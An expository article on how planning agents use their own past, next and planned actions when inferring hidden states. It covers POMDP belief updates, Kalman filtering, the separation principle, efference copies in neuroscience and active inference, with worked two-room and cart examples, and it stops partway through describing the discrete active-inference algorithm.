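# Should a planning agent model its own actions when it infers hidden states?

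## Hidden states, actions and beliefs

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions, such as a robot, a program, an animal or a person. A planning agent chooses by working out where its actions would lead. Usually it cannot observe everything that matters. The part of the world it cannot observe directly is called the hidden state, and the agent must infer it. For example, a doctor infers an infection from its symptoms, and a delivery robot infers its position on the floor plan from the stretch of corridor it sees.

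An agent's own actions can inform its inference about hidden states. Someone walking through a dark house at night knows roughly where they are because they remember turning left at the stairs. If they forget the turn, they will mistake the door frame they touch for a different one. In this case the action is a cause of the hidden state, which is the person's location. But an action can also be evidence of a hidden state that caused it. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) gives the example of looking at cat pictures online, which is a means of procrastination and may also be evidence that the air in the room is bad. Should a person who notices they are doing this conclude that the air is more likely to be bad, and should they conclude it even earlier, when they only intend to look? Roboticists, neuroscientists, statisticians and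 philosophers have answered such questions differently, in part because they had different actions in mind.

### The standard model

A common starting point is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a model in which states change with actions and observations reveal the states imperfectly. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought to AI the techniques that operations researchers had developed for it. Their definition has six components:

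- $S$, a finite set of states of the world;
- $A$, a finite set of actions;
- $T(s,a,s')$, the probability that the world ends up in state $s'$ if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$;
- $R(s,a)$, the reward the agent can expect for taking $a$ in $s$;
- $\Omega$, a finite set of observations;
- $O(s',a,o)$, the probability that the agent observes $o$ after action $a$ has led to state $s'$.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. Given those two, the earlier history doesn't help predict the next state.

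Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot in a large office building that sometimes stays put when it tries to move and sometimes mistakes a corridor for a corner. The robot needs more than a single best guess about its position. If it is almost certain that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, for example, it may be sensible to go and read a sign. So the agent keeps a *belief*, a probability distribution over the hidden states, written $b(s)$.

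After each action and observation the agent updates its belief in two steps. Suppose it holds belief $b$, takes action $a$ and then observes $o$. It first predicts where the action has left the world:

$$\bar b(s') = \sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\, b(s)$$

Then it corrects the prediction by Bayes' rule, giving more weight to the states that make the observation likely:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\bar b(s')}{\sum_{s''} O(s'',a,o)\,\bar b(s'')}$$

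The denominator only makes the probabilities sum to one. The action appears in both steps because an agent's observation can depend on its action as well as on the resulting state.

Roboticists call this procedure the Bayes filter. In *Probabilistic Robotics*, Thrun, Burgard and Fox (2005) note that the motion step tends to lose information, because motors are noisy, while the sensing step tends to add it. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that once the agent has computed its belief properly, no further detail about its past actions or observations would improve its estimate of the present state. The agent can therefore discard its record of them, provided that it has already used each one to update the belief. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) still introduces the belief as the classical tool for studying POMDPs. It uses a variant in which each state produces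 exactly one observation, so the agent corrects its belief by ruling out the states that do not match the observation and rescaling the probabilities of the rest.

### Two rooms

A small example shows how much the action matters. An agent is in one of two rooms, L or R, and assigns probability 0.8 to being in L. It can choose "switch", which moves it to the other room with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves it in place, or "stay", which never moves it. Its sensor identifies the correct room with probability 0.75. The agent chooses "switch", and the sensor then reads "R".

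The first step is prediction. The agent can now be in L either because it started in L and the switch failed, or because it started in R and the switch worked.

$$\bar b(L) = 0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.26$$

That leaves 0.74 for R. Now correct. The sensor reads "R" with probability 0.25 in room L and 0.75 in room R, so

$$b'(L) = \frac{0.25 \times 0.26}{0.25 \times 0.26 + 0.75 \times 0.74} = \frac{0.065}{0.62} \approx 0.10$$

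The agent is about 90% sure that it is in R.

Now suppose that the agent updates as if it had not acted. Call this action-ignoring inference. It skips the first step, keeps 0.8 as its prior probability for L, and applies the same sensor reading:

$$b'(L) = \frac{0.25 \times 0.8}{0.25 \times 0.8 + 0.75 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.20}{0.35} \approx 0.57$$

The agent still assigns a higher probability to being in room L. The mistake is in its prior, which describes the room it was in before it moved. Its sensor works, and it applies Bayes' rule correctly.

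Leaving the action out is equivalent to assuming that the agent chose "stay", because the calculation that gives 0.57 is the one that would be correct for that action. It is therefore not a cautious or neutral option. Thrun and colleagues likewise set up their filter to take exactly one control per time step, and they count doing nothing as a control. Ignoring the action also differs from not knowing it, because an agent that lost its record of what it did could still consider both possibilities and weigh each by how well it fits the sensor reading.

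Sometimes nearly everything an agent learns comes from knowing which action it took. Kaelbling and colleagues describe four squares in a row, with a goal on the third. The other three look identical, and the agent starts out equally unsure which of them it is in. It tries to move east, which succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves it west. If it is at an end of the row and cannot move, it stays put. After this first move it does not see the goal, so its belief over the four squares becomes 0.100, 0.450, 0 and 0.450. It tries east again, still does not see the goal, and its belief becomes 0.100, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. The agent now believes it is probably in the far-right square, although both of its observations were the same. An agent that ignored its actions would keep assigning one third to each of the three squares, however many times it moved without seeing the goal.

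### Filtering, prediction and smoothing

Besides estimating where it is now, the agent may want to know where it will be or where it was. *Bayesian Filtering and Smoothing* (Särkkä and Svensson, 2023) distinguishes these tasks by whether the state is at, after or before the time of the latest measurement. Filtering estimates the present state from all measurements so far. Prediction estimates a future state from the same measurements. Smoothing re-estimates an earlier state, also using measurements made after it.

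Their basic formulas condition on measurements alone. For an agent that acts, the formulas must also condition on actions, and which actions they include depends on the task. Here $o_{1:t}$ denotes the observations up to time $t$, and $a_{1:t-1}$ denotes the actions taken before it. The last column of the table applies each task to the two-room agent just after it has switched and read "R".

| Task | Distribution | Actions it needs | Two-room result |
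|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | $P(s_t \mid o_{1:t}, a_{1:t-1})$ | those already taken | in L now: 0.10 |
| Prediction, one step ahead | $P(s_{t+1} \mid o_{1:t}, a_{1:t-1}, a_t)$ | those already taken and the one about to come | in L next: 0.10 after "stay", 0.82 after "switch" |
| Smoothing, for an earlier time $k$ | $P(s_k \mid o_{1:t}, a_{1:t-1})$ | those already taken, including any after time $k$ | in L at the start: 0.90 |

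In the smoothing result, the agent's probability for having started in L rose from 0.80 to 0.90 after the sensor read "R". This is because the agent had switched before that reading, and a switch from L is the most likely way to end up in R. An agent that ignores its actions believes that it never moved, so the same reading lowers its probability for having started in L to 0.57.

### Past, next and planned actions

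At time $t$, past actions are the ones the agent has already taken, $a_1$ to $a_{t-1}$. The next action, $a_t$, is the one it is choosing now. Planned actions, from $a_{t+1}$ on, are the ones it expects to take after that. The next action counts as a future action because, as *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) notes, the agent carries it out only after inferring the state and planning. The paper compares simulated agents that know their past actions with agents that don't.

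A plan can take two forms, and the word "policy" is used for both. An action sequence is a fixed list, such as "switch, then stay". A policy is a rule that gives an action for each history of actions and observations, such as "switch; if the sensor then reads 'L', switch again, otherwise stay". Kaelbling and colleagues prefer rules because a fixed list will rarely play out as expected in an uncertain world. They draw a policy as a tree, with the first action at the root and a branch for every possible observation. Papers on active inference, which describes perception and action as approximate Bayesian inference, often use "policy" to mean an action sequence. The difference matters to an agent that predicts its own actions. With an action sequence, it knows what its second action will be. With the rule above, the two-room agent, starting from 0.8 for L, knows only that it will switch again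 with probability 0.38, the chance that the sensor reads "L" after the first switch.

A person can consistently hold different views on whether past and future actions are evidence about a hidden state. Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent, all of which treat their past actions as evidence about the hidden state. The first uses only past actions, the second also counts the action it is about to take, and the third counts its whole future policy. The first agent therefore learns nothing about the hidden state from a choice while making it, but counts the same choice as evidence one step later. Whether that is sensible is open to argument, but the argument requires distinguishing past actions, the action about to be taken and the future policy, instead of calling them all "the agent's actions".

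### Why a plan leaves the present belief alone

In a standard POMDP, the agent's next and planned actions change its predictions but not its belief about the present state. The two-room agent believes it is in L now with probability 0.10, whether it plans to stay or switch. It expects to be in L afterwards with probability 0.10 if it plans to stay and 0.82 if it plans to switch.

The reason is in the definition. Of the six components, none gives the probability of an action. $T$ and $O$ take the action as an input, from outside the model, much as a function takes an argument. Let $h_t$ stand for the agent's history, meaning its observations up to now and its past actions, and $b_t$ for the belief it has computed from them. The probability of a present state, a next state and a next observation together is

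$$P(s_t, s_{t+1}, o_{t+1} \mid h_t;\, a_t) = b_t(s_t)\; T(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\; O(s_{t+1},a_t,o_{t+1})$$

Summing this product over every possible next observation and next state recovers the belief about the present state, because $O$ sums to one, then $T$ sums to one, leaving $b_t(s_t)$. A longer plan only adds more factors of the same kind, which also sum to one. An observation, however, can change this belief. The agent's estimate of its starting room rose from 0.80 to 0.90 when the sensor read "R". The switch alone would have left the estimate at 0.80, since it only determined how the agent should interpret the reading.

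One could object that the model gets this result by refusing to ask how likely the action was. So give the action a probability and see what happens. Bayes' rule then yields

$$P(s_t \mid h_t, a_t) = \frac{P(a_t \mid s_t, h_t)}{P(a_t \mid h_t)}\; b_t(s_t)$$

The belief does not change when the fraction equals one, which happens when, given the agent's history, the action is equally likely in every hidden state. Thrun and colleagues need this condition to derive the Bayes filter. They drop the newest control from the belief about the state that preceded it, and justify this by assuming that the robot's controls are chosen at random.

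The derivation holds as long as the agent chooses its actions on the basis of its history, even if the choice isn't random. The POMDP agent of Kaelbling and colleagues meets this condition because its policy computes each action from its belief, which comes from its history. *On Separation Between Learning and Control in Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2022) similarly proves that, in control systems, the belief about the state does not depend on the control strategy, given the record of observations and actions. Two controllers with the same model and the same record should therefore have the same beliefs, even if their aims are quite different.

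The filter assumes that nothing hidden influences both the state and the choice of action. This can fail in ordinary machines. Thrun and colleagues list variables in the robot's own control software, such as a target location that shapes a whole run of commands, among the things that violate the filter's assumptions. They add that filters are surprisingly robust to such violations in practice. But if the person who set the target could see where the robot was standing, the robot's commands would carry information about its position, and the standard update would discard that information.

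### Conditioning and intervention

If something hidden does influence the choice, the agent can take its action into account in two ways, which give different answers. Suppose a magnetic field in room L disturbs the agent's controller, so that the controller issues "switch" with probability 0.6 in L and 0.3 in R. The agent again starts by assigning probability 0.8 to being in L.

Conditioning means updating on an event by Bayes' rule, so that the event counts as evidence about its causes as well as its effects. An agent that conditions on its own choice to switch gets

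$$P(L \mid \text{switch}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.8}{0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2} \approx 0.89$$

The agent has become more confident that it is in L *before the switch takes effect*, because the controller tends to switch in L.

Intervention, written $do(a)$, means setting the action from outside, so that it is evidence only about its effects. If an engineer overrides the controller and presses "switch" by hand, an observer learns nothing about the room from the press. Everitt and colleagues formalize this. If $e$ is what the agent perceives afterwards, the full model is $P(s)\,P(a \mid s)\,P(e \mid s,a)$. The intervention deletes the middle factor, which describes how the hidden state influences the action. The remaining factors give $P(L \mid do(\text{switch})) = P(L) = 0.8$. Knowing which factor to delete requires a causal graph, a diagram of what influences what. The web page *Bayesian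 control rule* describes the same contrast as one between seeing and doing.

When the assumption about hidden influences holds, $P(a \mid s)$ is the same for every $s$, so conditioning on an action and intervening on it give the same result. Someone working with ordinary POMDPs may therefore never have to choose between them.

### Five views

The main positions on how an agent's actions should enter its inference are these:

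- Past actions are known inputs, and an action-aware agent, which has a record of what it did, should use that record whenever it updates its belief.
- Past actions can be unknown causes, and an action-unaware agent, which has no such record, can infer from its observations what it probably did, as in *Active inference for action-unaware agents*.
- An agent's own actions are interventions, so it should learn from what follows them and never from the fact that it chose them, which is the position of *Bayesian control rule*.
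- An agent's own actions are evidence about whatever led to them, and on some versions, including one that Everitt and colleagues formalise, this holds even for actions that the agent has only planned.
- An agent is embedded, meaning that it is part of the world it reasons about and that the world may predict, copy or change it, so its model of the world needs a self-model, a part that predicts its own actions.

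## Agents that know what they did

An agent can often record its past actions with little effort, and the record removes a source of uncertainty. A robot's program issues every motor command, so it can also store every command. The robot then doesn't have to work out from its camera whether it turned left or right, and can use the camera to estimate what it doesn't know, such as how far its wheels slipped.

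The agent knows which command it chose, but not the outcome. The two-room agent knows that it chose "switch", and the transition probabilities in its model represent its uncertainty about whether the switch worked.

### The Kalman filter with a known action

Control engineers usually work with quantities that vary continuously, such as position and speed. Their standard method for estimating them is the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. It is the Bayes filter for a world in which states change linearly and all noise is Gaussian, meaning that it follows a bell curve:

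$$s_{t+1} = F s_t + B a_t + w_t, \qquad o_{t+1} = H s_{t+1} + v_{t+1}$$

The matrix $F$ describes how the state changes by itself, $B$ how the action changes it, and $H$ how the sensors respond to it. The motion noise $w$ and the sensor noise $v$ have mean zero and covariances $W$ and $V$. The agent's belief is then always a bell curve too, so the agent only has to store the belief's mean $m_t$ (the estimate) and covariance $P_t$ (the uncertainty).

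As before, the agent first predicts and then corrects. The prediction is

$$\bar m = F m_t + B a_t, \qquad \bar P = F P_t F^\top + W$$

and the correction is

$$K = \bar P H^\top (H \bar P H^\top + V)^{-1}, \qquad m_{t+1} = \bar m + K(o_{t+1} - H\bar m), \qquad P_{t+1} = (I - KH)\bar P$$

The gain $K$ sets how far the agent moves its estimate towards the new observation. The action appears in the equation for the predicted mean but not in those for the covariance, so a known action shifts the estimate without changing its uncertainty.

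An agent driving a cart along a straight track estimates the cart's position at 10 metres, with a variance of 4. It commands a move of 5 metres forward, and the motor adds noise with a variance of 1, so the agent predicts a position of 15 with a variance of 5. A position sensor with a noise variance of 5 then reads 16. The Kalman gain is 5/(5 + 5) = 0.5, so the new estimate is 15.5 with a variance of 2.5. If the agent had commanded a move of 5 metres backward, it would have predicted a position of 5, but the variance would still have been 5 before the reading and 2.5 after it.

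If the agent ignored its forward move, it would start from 10 instead of 15 and arrive at an estimate of 13, which is 2.5 metres from the right answer. Its variance would still be 2.5, so it would be as confident as the agent that used the record. If an agent knew only that it had moved 5 metres in one direction or the other, with equal probability, its variance would at least reflect that uncertainty. Before the sensor reading, the variance would be 5 + 25 = 30, where the 25 comes from not knowing the direction.

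A known action leaves the uncertainty alone because it moves the true state and the prediction by the same amount. Subtract the prediction from the true next state, and $B a_t$ cancels:

$$s_{t+1} - \bar m = F(s_t - m_t) + w_t$$

The same cancellation occurs without any noise. Chen and Tomizuka's lecture notes, *Stochastic State Estimation (Kalman Filter)*, begin with an estimator for a noise-free system. Its error $e$ follows $e_{t+1} = (F - KH)e_t$, which contains no action, so an engineer can choose $K$ to make the error decay to zero whatever the controller does. Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *Nonmodular architectures of cognitive systems based on active inference*, give the continuous-time version, in which the action again enters the equation for the estimate but not the one for the covariance.

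In this model, the agent can work out how uncertain it will be at every future step before it takes any action. It also has no reason to act in order to learn about the state, since every action leaves it equally uncertain. This is a special feature of linear-Gaussian models. The office robot of Kaelbling and colleagues can go and read a sign to find out which floor it is on, and the two-room agent is less certain of its location after switching rooms than after staying, because a switch can fail. Both agents still need to know their actions, but those actions change their uncertainty as well as their best guess.

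### Estimate first, then control

The cancellation also simplifies the choice of the next action. Suppose the agent wants to keep the state near zero without using too much effort, and pays a cost of $s^\top M s + a^\top N a$ at each step. It doesn't know $s$, but it can compute the expected cost of the state from its belief:

$$E[s^\top M s] = m^\top M m + \mathrm{tr}(MP)$$

The first term is the cost if the agent's estimate were exactly right, and the second is the cost of being uncertain. For the cart at 15.5 metres with a variance of 2.5, the expected squared distance from zero is 240.25 + 2.5. Since no action changes $P$ now or later, the agent can ignore the second term and act as if the estimate were the true state. The best action is then a fixed multiple of the estimate, $a_t = -D_t m_t$.

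This is an instance of the separation principle, in which, under certain conditions, an engineer can design the best estimator and the best controller independently, connect them, and obtain the best overall system. The noise affects only the filter's gain $K$, and the costs affect only the controller's gain $D$. If the goal changes, the engineer has to redesign the controller but can keep the filter.

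Baltieri and Buckley tested such a system on a simulated block that slides without friction and has to come to rest at a target. They started it from five random positions and speeds. In all five runs the filter tracked the block closely and the controller brought it to the target, as long as no outside force interfered.

They list five conditions for the principle:

- the dynamics and the sensors are linear;
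- the noise is Gaussian, has mean zero and is independent from moment to moment;
- the estimator has the correct covariances of the noise;
- the cost is quadratic;
- the estimator knows every input that acts on the system, including the agent's own motor commands.

In an earlier paper, *The modularity of action and perception revisited* (2018), Baltieri and Buckley argue that a system can meet the first four conditions approximately. For example, an engineer can treat a curved relationship as straight near the point of interest, or use a rough estimate of the noise. They do not think it is clear what meeting the fifth condition approximately would mean. Although they criticize the separation principle as a model of living things, they agree with its defenders that the estimator needs the record of actions.

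The separation principle is hard to prove because the controller's actions depend on observations, which in turn depend on earlier actions. If the controller follows a nonlinear rule, the states it produces are no longer Gaussian, even when all the noise is. Georgiou and Lindquist (2011), in *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux*, point out that early treatments overlooked this. They prove the principle for continuous time by treating a control law as a rule that acts on each actual path of observations, as a physical device would. Their proof also covers many kinds of non-Gaussian noise.

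In discrete time, recording the agent's actions already solves much of the problem, because the filter needs only the actions, not the rule that produced them.

### Copies of motor commands in the brain

An animal has the same problem as the cart. When you turn your eyes, the image of the room sweeps across your retinas as it would if the room itself had moved, yet the room appears to stay still. If you gently push on the side of one eye through the lid, the room seems to jump, although the image may move no further than in an ordinary glance.

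The usual explanation is that the brain keeps a copy of its commands to the eye muscles. In 1950 the physiologists Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt named such a copy an *efference copy*, and many neuroscientists use "corollary discharge" for the same or a closely related signal. A *forward model* uses the copy to predict the command's effect on the senses. The brain then subtracts the prediction from the actual input and attributes the remainder to the world. If it commands an eye movement that should shift the image by 10 degrees, and the image shifts by 12, the other 2 degrees probably come from something moving in the world. When a finger pushes the eye, the brain sends no command to the eye muscles, so it has no prediction to subtract.

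The Kalman filter does the same subtraction in its correction step, where $o_{t+1} - H\bar m$ is the observation minus a prediction that includes the effect of the action. Baltieri and Buckley explain that in a system built on the separation principle, the estimator sends its estimate to the controller, and the controller sends back a copy of its command. Without that copy, they write, the estimates soon become imprecise and the control unstable, though they doubt that animals need such a copy to control their movements.

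Sarah-Jayne Blakemore, Chris Frith and Daniel Wolpert tested the idea of subtraction in a tickling experiment published in 1999. Participants moved a robotic device with their left hand, and a second robot stroked their right palm with foam. When the stroke followed the hand's movement directly, participants rated it as less tickly than the same stroke produced by the robot alone. The experimenters then delayed the stroke by a fraction of a second, or rotated its direction relative to the hand's movement. Participants rated the touch as more tickly as the delay or rotation increased.

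The participants caused the touch in every condition except the one where the robot acted alone. If knowing "I am doing this" were enough to dull the sensation, a short delay should have made little difference. The result suggests instead that the brain predicts when and where the touch will come, and dulls the sensation to the extent that the prediction fits. But the experiment cannot establish that the prediction comes from a copy of the command, because the participants could also feel their left hand moving, and the brain could have used that feeling to predict the touch.

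Marc Sommer and Robert Wurtz studied the copy more directly in a 2002 study of monkeys. The monkeys had to look at two targets in sequence, but both targets flashed briefly and disappeared before the eyes began to move. Suppose the first target is 10 degrees to the right of the starting point and the second is 10 degrees directly above the first. From the starting point, the second target is up and to the right, but once the eyes have reached the first target, the correct movement is straight up. A monkey that failed to account for its first movement would look up and to the right, and miss the second target.

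Sommer and Wurtz studied a pathway that runs from the midbrain through the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to an area of the frontal cortex that helps control the eyes. When they temporarily silenced the relay with a drug, the monkeys could still make single eye movements accurately. But in the two-step task, their second movements missed in the direction expected if the brain had not fully accounted for the first.

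The monkeys partly made the mistake of action-ignoring inference, interpreting an old observation as if they had not moved since. Their errors were much smaller than losing the whole copy would have caused, perhaps because the drug blocked only part of the signal or because the brain has other ways to track the eyes. Still, the eye muscles and their sensory nerves were intact, so feedback from the muscles was not enough to correct the error. This makes the study better evidence for a copy of the command than the tickling experiment is.

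### Action-aware active inference

In active inference, an agent infers hidden states by minimizing variational free energy. For a belief $Q(s)$ and an observation $o$, this quantity is

$$\mathcal F = D_{KL}\big[Q(s)\,\|\,P(s \mid o)\big] - \ln P(o)$$

The first term measures how far the belief is from the exact Bayesian answer, and is zero when they match. The second measures how surprising the observation is under the agent's model. The agent can compute $\mathcal F$ without knowing the exact answer, so it can look for the belief that minimizes $\mathcal F$.

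Heins, Millidge and colleagues (2022), in *pymdp*, introduced a Python library for simulating such agents in POMDPs. By default, the agent in their library knows its last action with certainty and updates its belief by

$$Q(s_t) = \sigma\Big(\ln P(o_t \mid s_t) + \ln \sum_{s_{t-1}} P(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\, Q(s_{t-1})\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ turns a list of scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling them to sum to one. The sum over $s_{t-1}$ is the prediction step of the Bayes filter, and adding the logarithm of $P(o_t \mid s_t)$ amounts to multiplying by the probability of the observation. With a single hidden variable, such as the room, the result is exactly the Bayes filter's. The two-room agent again arrives at a probability of 0.10 for being in L. When the state has several parts, such as an object's position and its identity, the library saves computation by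 treating the agent's beliefs about them as independent, and the result is then only approximate.

After updating its belief, the agent considers candidate action sequences. It starts every sequence from the same present belief and applies the transition probabilities of each planned action in turn. For the two-room agent, which has just switched and read "R", there are four sequences of two actions:

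| Action sequence | In L now | In L after one action | In L after two actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay, stay | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| stay, switch | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| switch, stay | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| switch, switch | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.25 |

The agent scores each sequence by its expected free energy $G$, for which lower is better. At each future step,

$$G = -\,(\text{expected information about the state}) - E\big[\ln \tilde P(o)\big]$$

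where $\tilde P(o)$ is a distribution that gives a high probability to the observations the agent prefers. Suppose the agent would like its sensor to read "L" and assigns that reading a preference of 0.9. Looking one step ahead, it expects 0.05 units of information from staying and 0.08 from switching. The average of $\ln \tilde P(o)$ is −1.64 if it stays and −0.86 if it switches. So $G$ is 1.59 for "stay" and 0.78 for "switch".

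The agent converts the scores into probabilities with $\sigma(-\gamma G)$, where $\gamma$ controls how strongly it favours the better option. With $\gamma = 1$, "switch" gets a probability of 0.69. With $\gamma = 16$, the default Heins and colleagues give, "switch" is almost certain. When sequences are longer, the agent adds up the probabilities of all sequences that have the same next action, and by default takes the action with the highest total. It then uses the action it took to form its next prior belief. The current pymdp documentation describes a function for this that takes the chosen action and the present belief as its inputs.

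*Active inference for action-unaware agents* describes a version of this approach in which each candidate plan is a complete list of actions from the start of an episode to its end. If the agent knows what it has done, all the plans that are still possible begin with the same actions. They therefore give the same beliefs about every state up to the present, and differ only after that point. In one of the paper's mazes, an agent with four possible moves takes three actions per episode, so it starts with 64 possible plans. After one action 16 remain, and after two, 4.

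The shared past also simplifies the choice between plans. In the general version of the algorithm, the agent gives a plan a high probability if its expected free energy is low and if it explains the observations so far, that is, if its variational free energy is low:

$$Q(\pi) = \sigma(-G_\pi - \mathcal F_\pi)$$

When all plans share one known past, they explain the past observations equally well. Those observations therefore add the same number to every plan's score, and $\sigma$ cancels it. They still determine the present belief from which every plan starts, but they no longer favour one plan over another.

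An action-aware agent needs only one set of beliefs about past states, which greatly reduces computation. According to the paper, inferring $n$ past states takes $O(n)$ computation for this agent and $O(nm)$ for an agent that has to repeat the inference for each of $m$ plans. In a grid world with 256 plans, the second agent does 256 times as much of this computation. The action-aware agent can still do smoothing, and pymdp has smoothing functions that use the recorded actions to select the right transition probabilities for each step.

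In active inference, whether an agent knows its past actions is a design choice. Heins and colleagues also offer an algorithm that needs more computation and infers past and future states separately for each plan, with the list of past actions as an optional input. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* describes the action-aware design as close to a return of the efference copy, which the classic form of the theory had tried to do without. An action-aware agent has to store what it sent to its muscles or motors and use it later to interpret its senses, which is the job for which neuroscientists proposed the efference copy. This is true even if, as one might argue, commands in active inference are predictions of what the body will sense, so that storing them is not the same as copying a motor command.

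## Agents that must infer what they did

In its classic form, active inference does not store an agent's past actions. Karl Friston, the neuroscientist who developed the theory, and several colleagues argue that the brain can control the body without a record of motor commands, because the signals it sends to the spinal cord are predictions of what the body will feel. A planning agent designed this way has to infer its past actions from its observations, as it infers everything else it cannot see.

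### Predictions in place of commands

An active inference agent can reduce a mismatch between prediction and sensation by changing the prediction, which is perception, or by changing the sensation, which is action. Adams, Shipp and Friston (2012), in *Predictions not commands*, apply this to proprioception, the sense of where your limbs are and how they are moving. Suppose your elbow is at 90 degrees and you are about to open it to 120. On their account, your motor cortex sends the spinal cord a prediction of the signals your muscles will send at 120 degrees. The spinal cord compares this with their current signals, and the difference drives motor neurons, which contract the muscle until the signals match the prediction. *Active inference, communication and hermeneutics* describes the prediction as a set point, so it works much like the temperature setting on a thermostat.

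The knee-jerk reflex uses the same kind of circuit as voluntary movement. A doctor's hammer stretches a muscle, which changes the sensation so that it no longer matches the prediction, whereas a voluntary movement creates the mismatch by changing the prediction.

*Active inference, sensory attenuation and illusions* gives the rule for action. Simplified, with $o$ for the sensations and $\varepsilon$ for the sensory prediction error, weighted by how reliable the agent takes the sensation to be, it is

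$$\dot a = -\frac{\partial \mathcal F}{\partial a} = -\frac{\partial o}{\partial a}\,\varepsilon$$

An action can lower free energy only by changing what the agent senses. The action rule therefore needs only the current error and the direction in which an action would shift the sensation, and a reflex can have that direction built in. The rule that updates the agent's beliefs contains the sensations and the beliefs but not the action $a$, so the agent learns about its own movements only through the sensations they cause. Perrinet, Adams and Friston (2014) use the same two rules in *Active inference, eye movements and oculomotor delays* and conclude that such an agent does not need an efference copy.

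The conventional account pairs the forward model described earlier with an inverse model, which computes the muscle commands that would produce a desired movement. In Adams and colleagues' account, a single model predicts sensations, and reflexes convert those predictions into muscle activity. *What is value—accumulated reward or evidence?* gives a more general reason for separating inference from action. Because an agent has to infer the hidden states, it cannot know how its actions affect them, so its actions should depend on what it observes.

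If motor cortex sends predictions, its signals should depend on context, because the muscle activity needed to bring a hand to a given place depends on where the hand starts. Adams and colleagues cite experiments by Michael Graziano in which half a second of electrical stimulation to a monkey's motor cortex moved its arm to a particular location from any starting position. They acknowledge that the method is controversial because such long stimulation is unnatural and may override the cortex's normal output. They also note that, with one partial exception, the connections that descend through the motor system resemble those that descend through the visual system, which carry predictions according to their theory. This anatomical evidence is indirect, because the form of a connection does not show what its signals represent.

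Delays are another problem for an account that relies on reflexes. Perrinet and colleagues estimate that an image on the human retina takes about 50 milliseconds to reach the brain areas that detect motion, and that a signal takes another 40 to reach the eye muscles. A tennis ball travelling at 20 metres per second covers 1 metre in the first interval and 0.8 in the second. Their simulated agent represents speed and acceleration as well as position, so it can extrapolate across both delays and send the eye a prediction of where the ball will be.

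*Embodied skillful performance* objects that the approach only appears to solve the hardest part of motor control. Many combinations of muscle activity can bring the hand to a cup, and something still has to select one. Choosing bodily sensations instead of commands may make that problem smaller, but it does not remove it. *Active inference and speech motor control*, a 2026 article that extends the theory to speech, notes that researchers still debate it even for hand movements, where they have studied it most.

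### Referent control

The idea that the brain specifies an outcome and leaves the reflexes to reach it is older than active inference. Adams and colleagues trace it to the servo hypothesis, which the physiologist P. A. Merton put forward more than half a century ago. Merton proposed that the brain sets a desired length for a muscle by adjusting the muscle's stretch sensors, and that a reflex then contracts the muscle to that length. Later experiments counted against this, because they showed that the brain activates the nerves to the sensors and the nerves to the muscle at the same time, and that the reflex is too weak to hold a muscle's length against a large change in load.

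Anatol Feldman's threshold control theory succeeded Merton's hypothesis and developed into what its supporters now call referent control. Each muscle has a threshold length, and a reflex begins to contract the muscle when it stretches beyond that length. To move a limb, the brain shifts the thresholds so that the limb's current position counts as stretched. The reflex then pulls the limb until the force of the muscles balances the load. Feldman calls this final position the equilibrium point. With the same thresholds, an arm holding a full cup settles lower than one holding an empty cup.

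This also explains why the reflexes that keep your arm in place don't resist the movement when you decide to move it. Once the thresholds have shifted, those reflexes pull the arm towards its new position.

In both theories, the brain doesn't have to calculate muscle commands, but the theories differ on what the descending signal means. For Feldman, it sets a threshold position, which is not a prediction. The loaded arm normally comes to rest some way from this position, and the distance isn't an error. In active inference, the signal predicts what the body will sense throughout the movement, including its speed and acceleration, whereas a threshold determines where the limb will settle and with what force.

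In referent control, the brain's own signals still play a part in perception. According to Adams and colleagues, the threshold position gives the brain a reference point for interpreting otherwise ambiguous signals from the muscles, which indicate how far the limb has departed from that position. Mark Latash, who works in the same tradition, asked in a 2021 review what an efference copy would be a copy of, and argued that perception often draws on distorted copies of the signals sent to the muscles. Researchers in this tradition reject the specific claim that the brain calculates the sensory effects of a muscle command and subtracts them.

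### How the discrete algorithm works

Reflexes can straighten an elbow, but choosing which room to walk to requires planning. *The Anatomy of Inference* explains how the theory connects the two. Models with discrete states and time steps suit planning sequences of actions, while movement involves continuous quantities such as muscle length. The planning model therefore supplies predictions, and the reflexes fulfil them.

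*Active inference for action-unaware agents* presents its action-unaware agent as the slower, more abstract counterpart of the reflex theory. The real action belongs to the process that generates the agent's observations, but the agent's model of that process omits it. The model instead has a random variable $\pi$ that represents an entire action sequence. In an episode with $T$ time steps, a sequence has $T-1$ actions. At time $t$, the first $t-1$ are hypotheses about past actions, the next is a candidate for the action the agent is about to take, and the rest are a plan.

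The algorithm follows Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Active inference on discrete state-spaces*. At each time step, the agent takes every candidate sequence in turn and asks what it should believe if that sequence were the true one. This gives a belief $Q(s_\tau \mid \pi)$ about the state at every time $\tau$, whether past, present or future. Leaving out a constant, the belief for a time in the middle of the episode is

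$$\ln Q(s_\tau \mid \pi) = \ln P(o_\tau \mid s_\tau) + E\big[\ln P(s_\tau \mid s_{\tau-1}, \pi)\big] + E\big[\ln P(s_{\tau+1} \mid s_\tau, \pi)\big]$$

The first term is the evidence from the observation at that time, and it is absent for future times. The other two carry information forward from the previous state and backward from the next one, each averaged over the agent's current belief about that state. Because each belief depends on its neighbours, the agent repeats the updates until the beliefs stop changing. This is a form of smoothing, done separately for each sequence.

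Next, the agent scores each sequence as an explanation of what it has observed. The score is the variational free energy under that sequence:

$$\mathcal F_\pi = E_{Q(s_{1:T}\mid\pi)}\big[\ln Q(s_{1:T}\mid\pi) - \ln P(o_{1:t}, s_{1:T}\mid\pi)\big]$$

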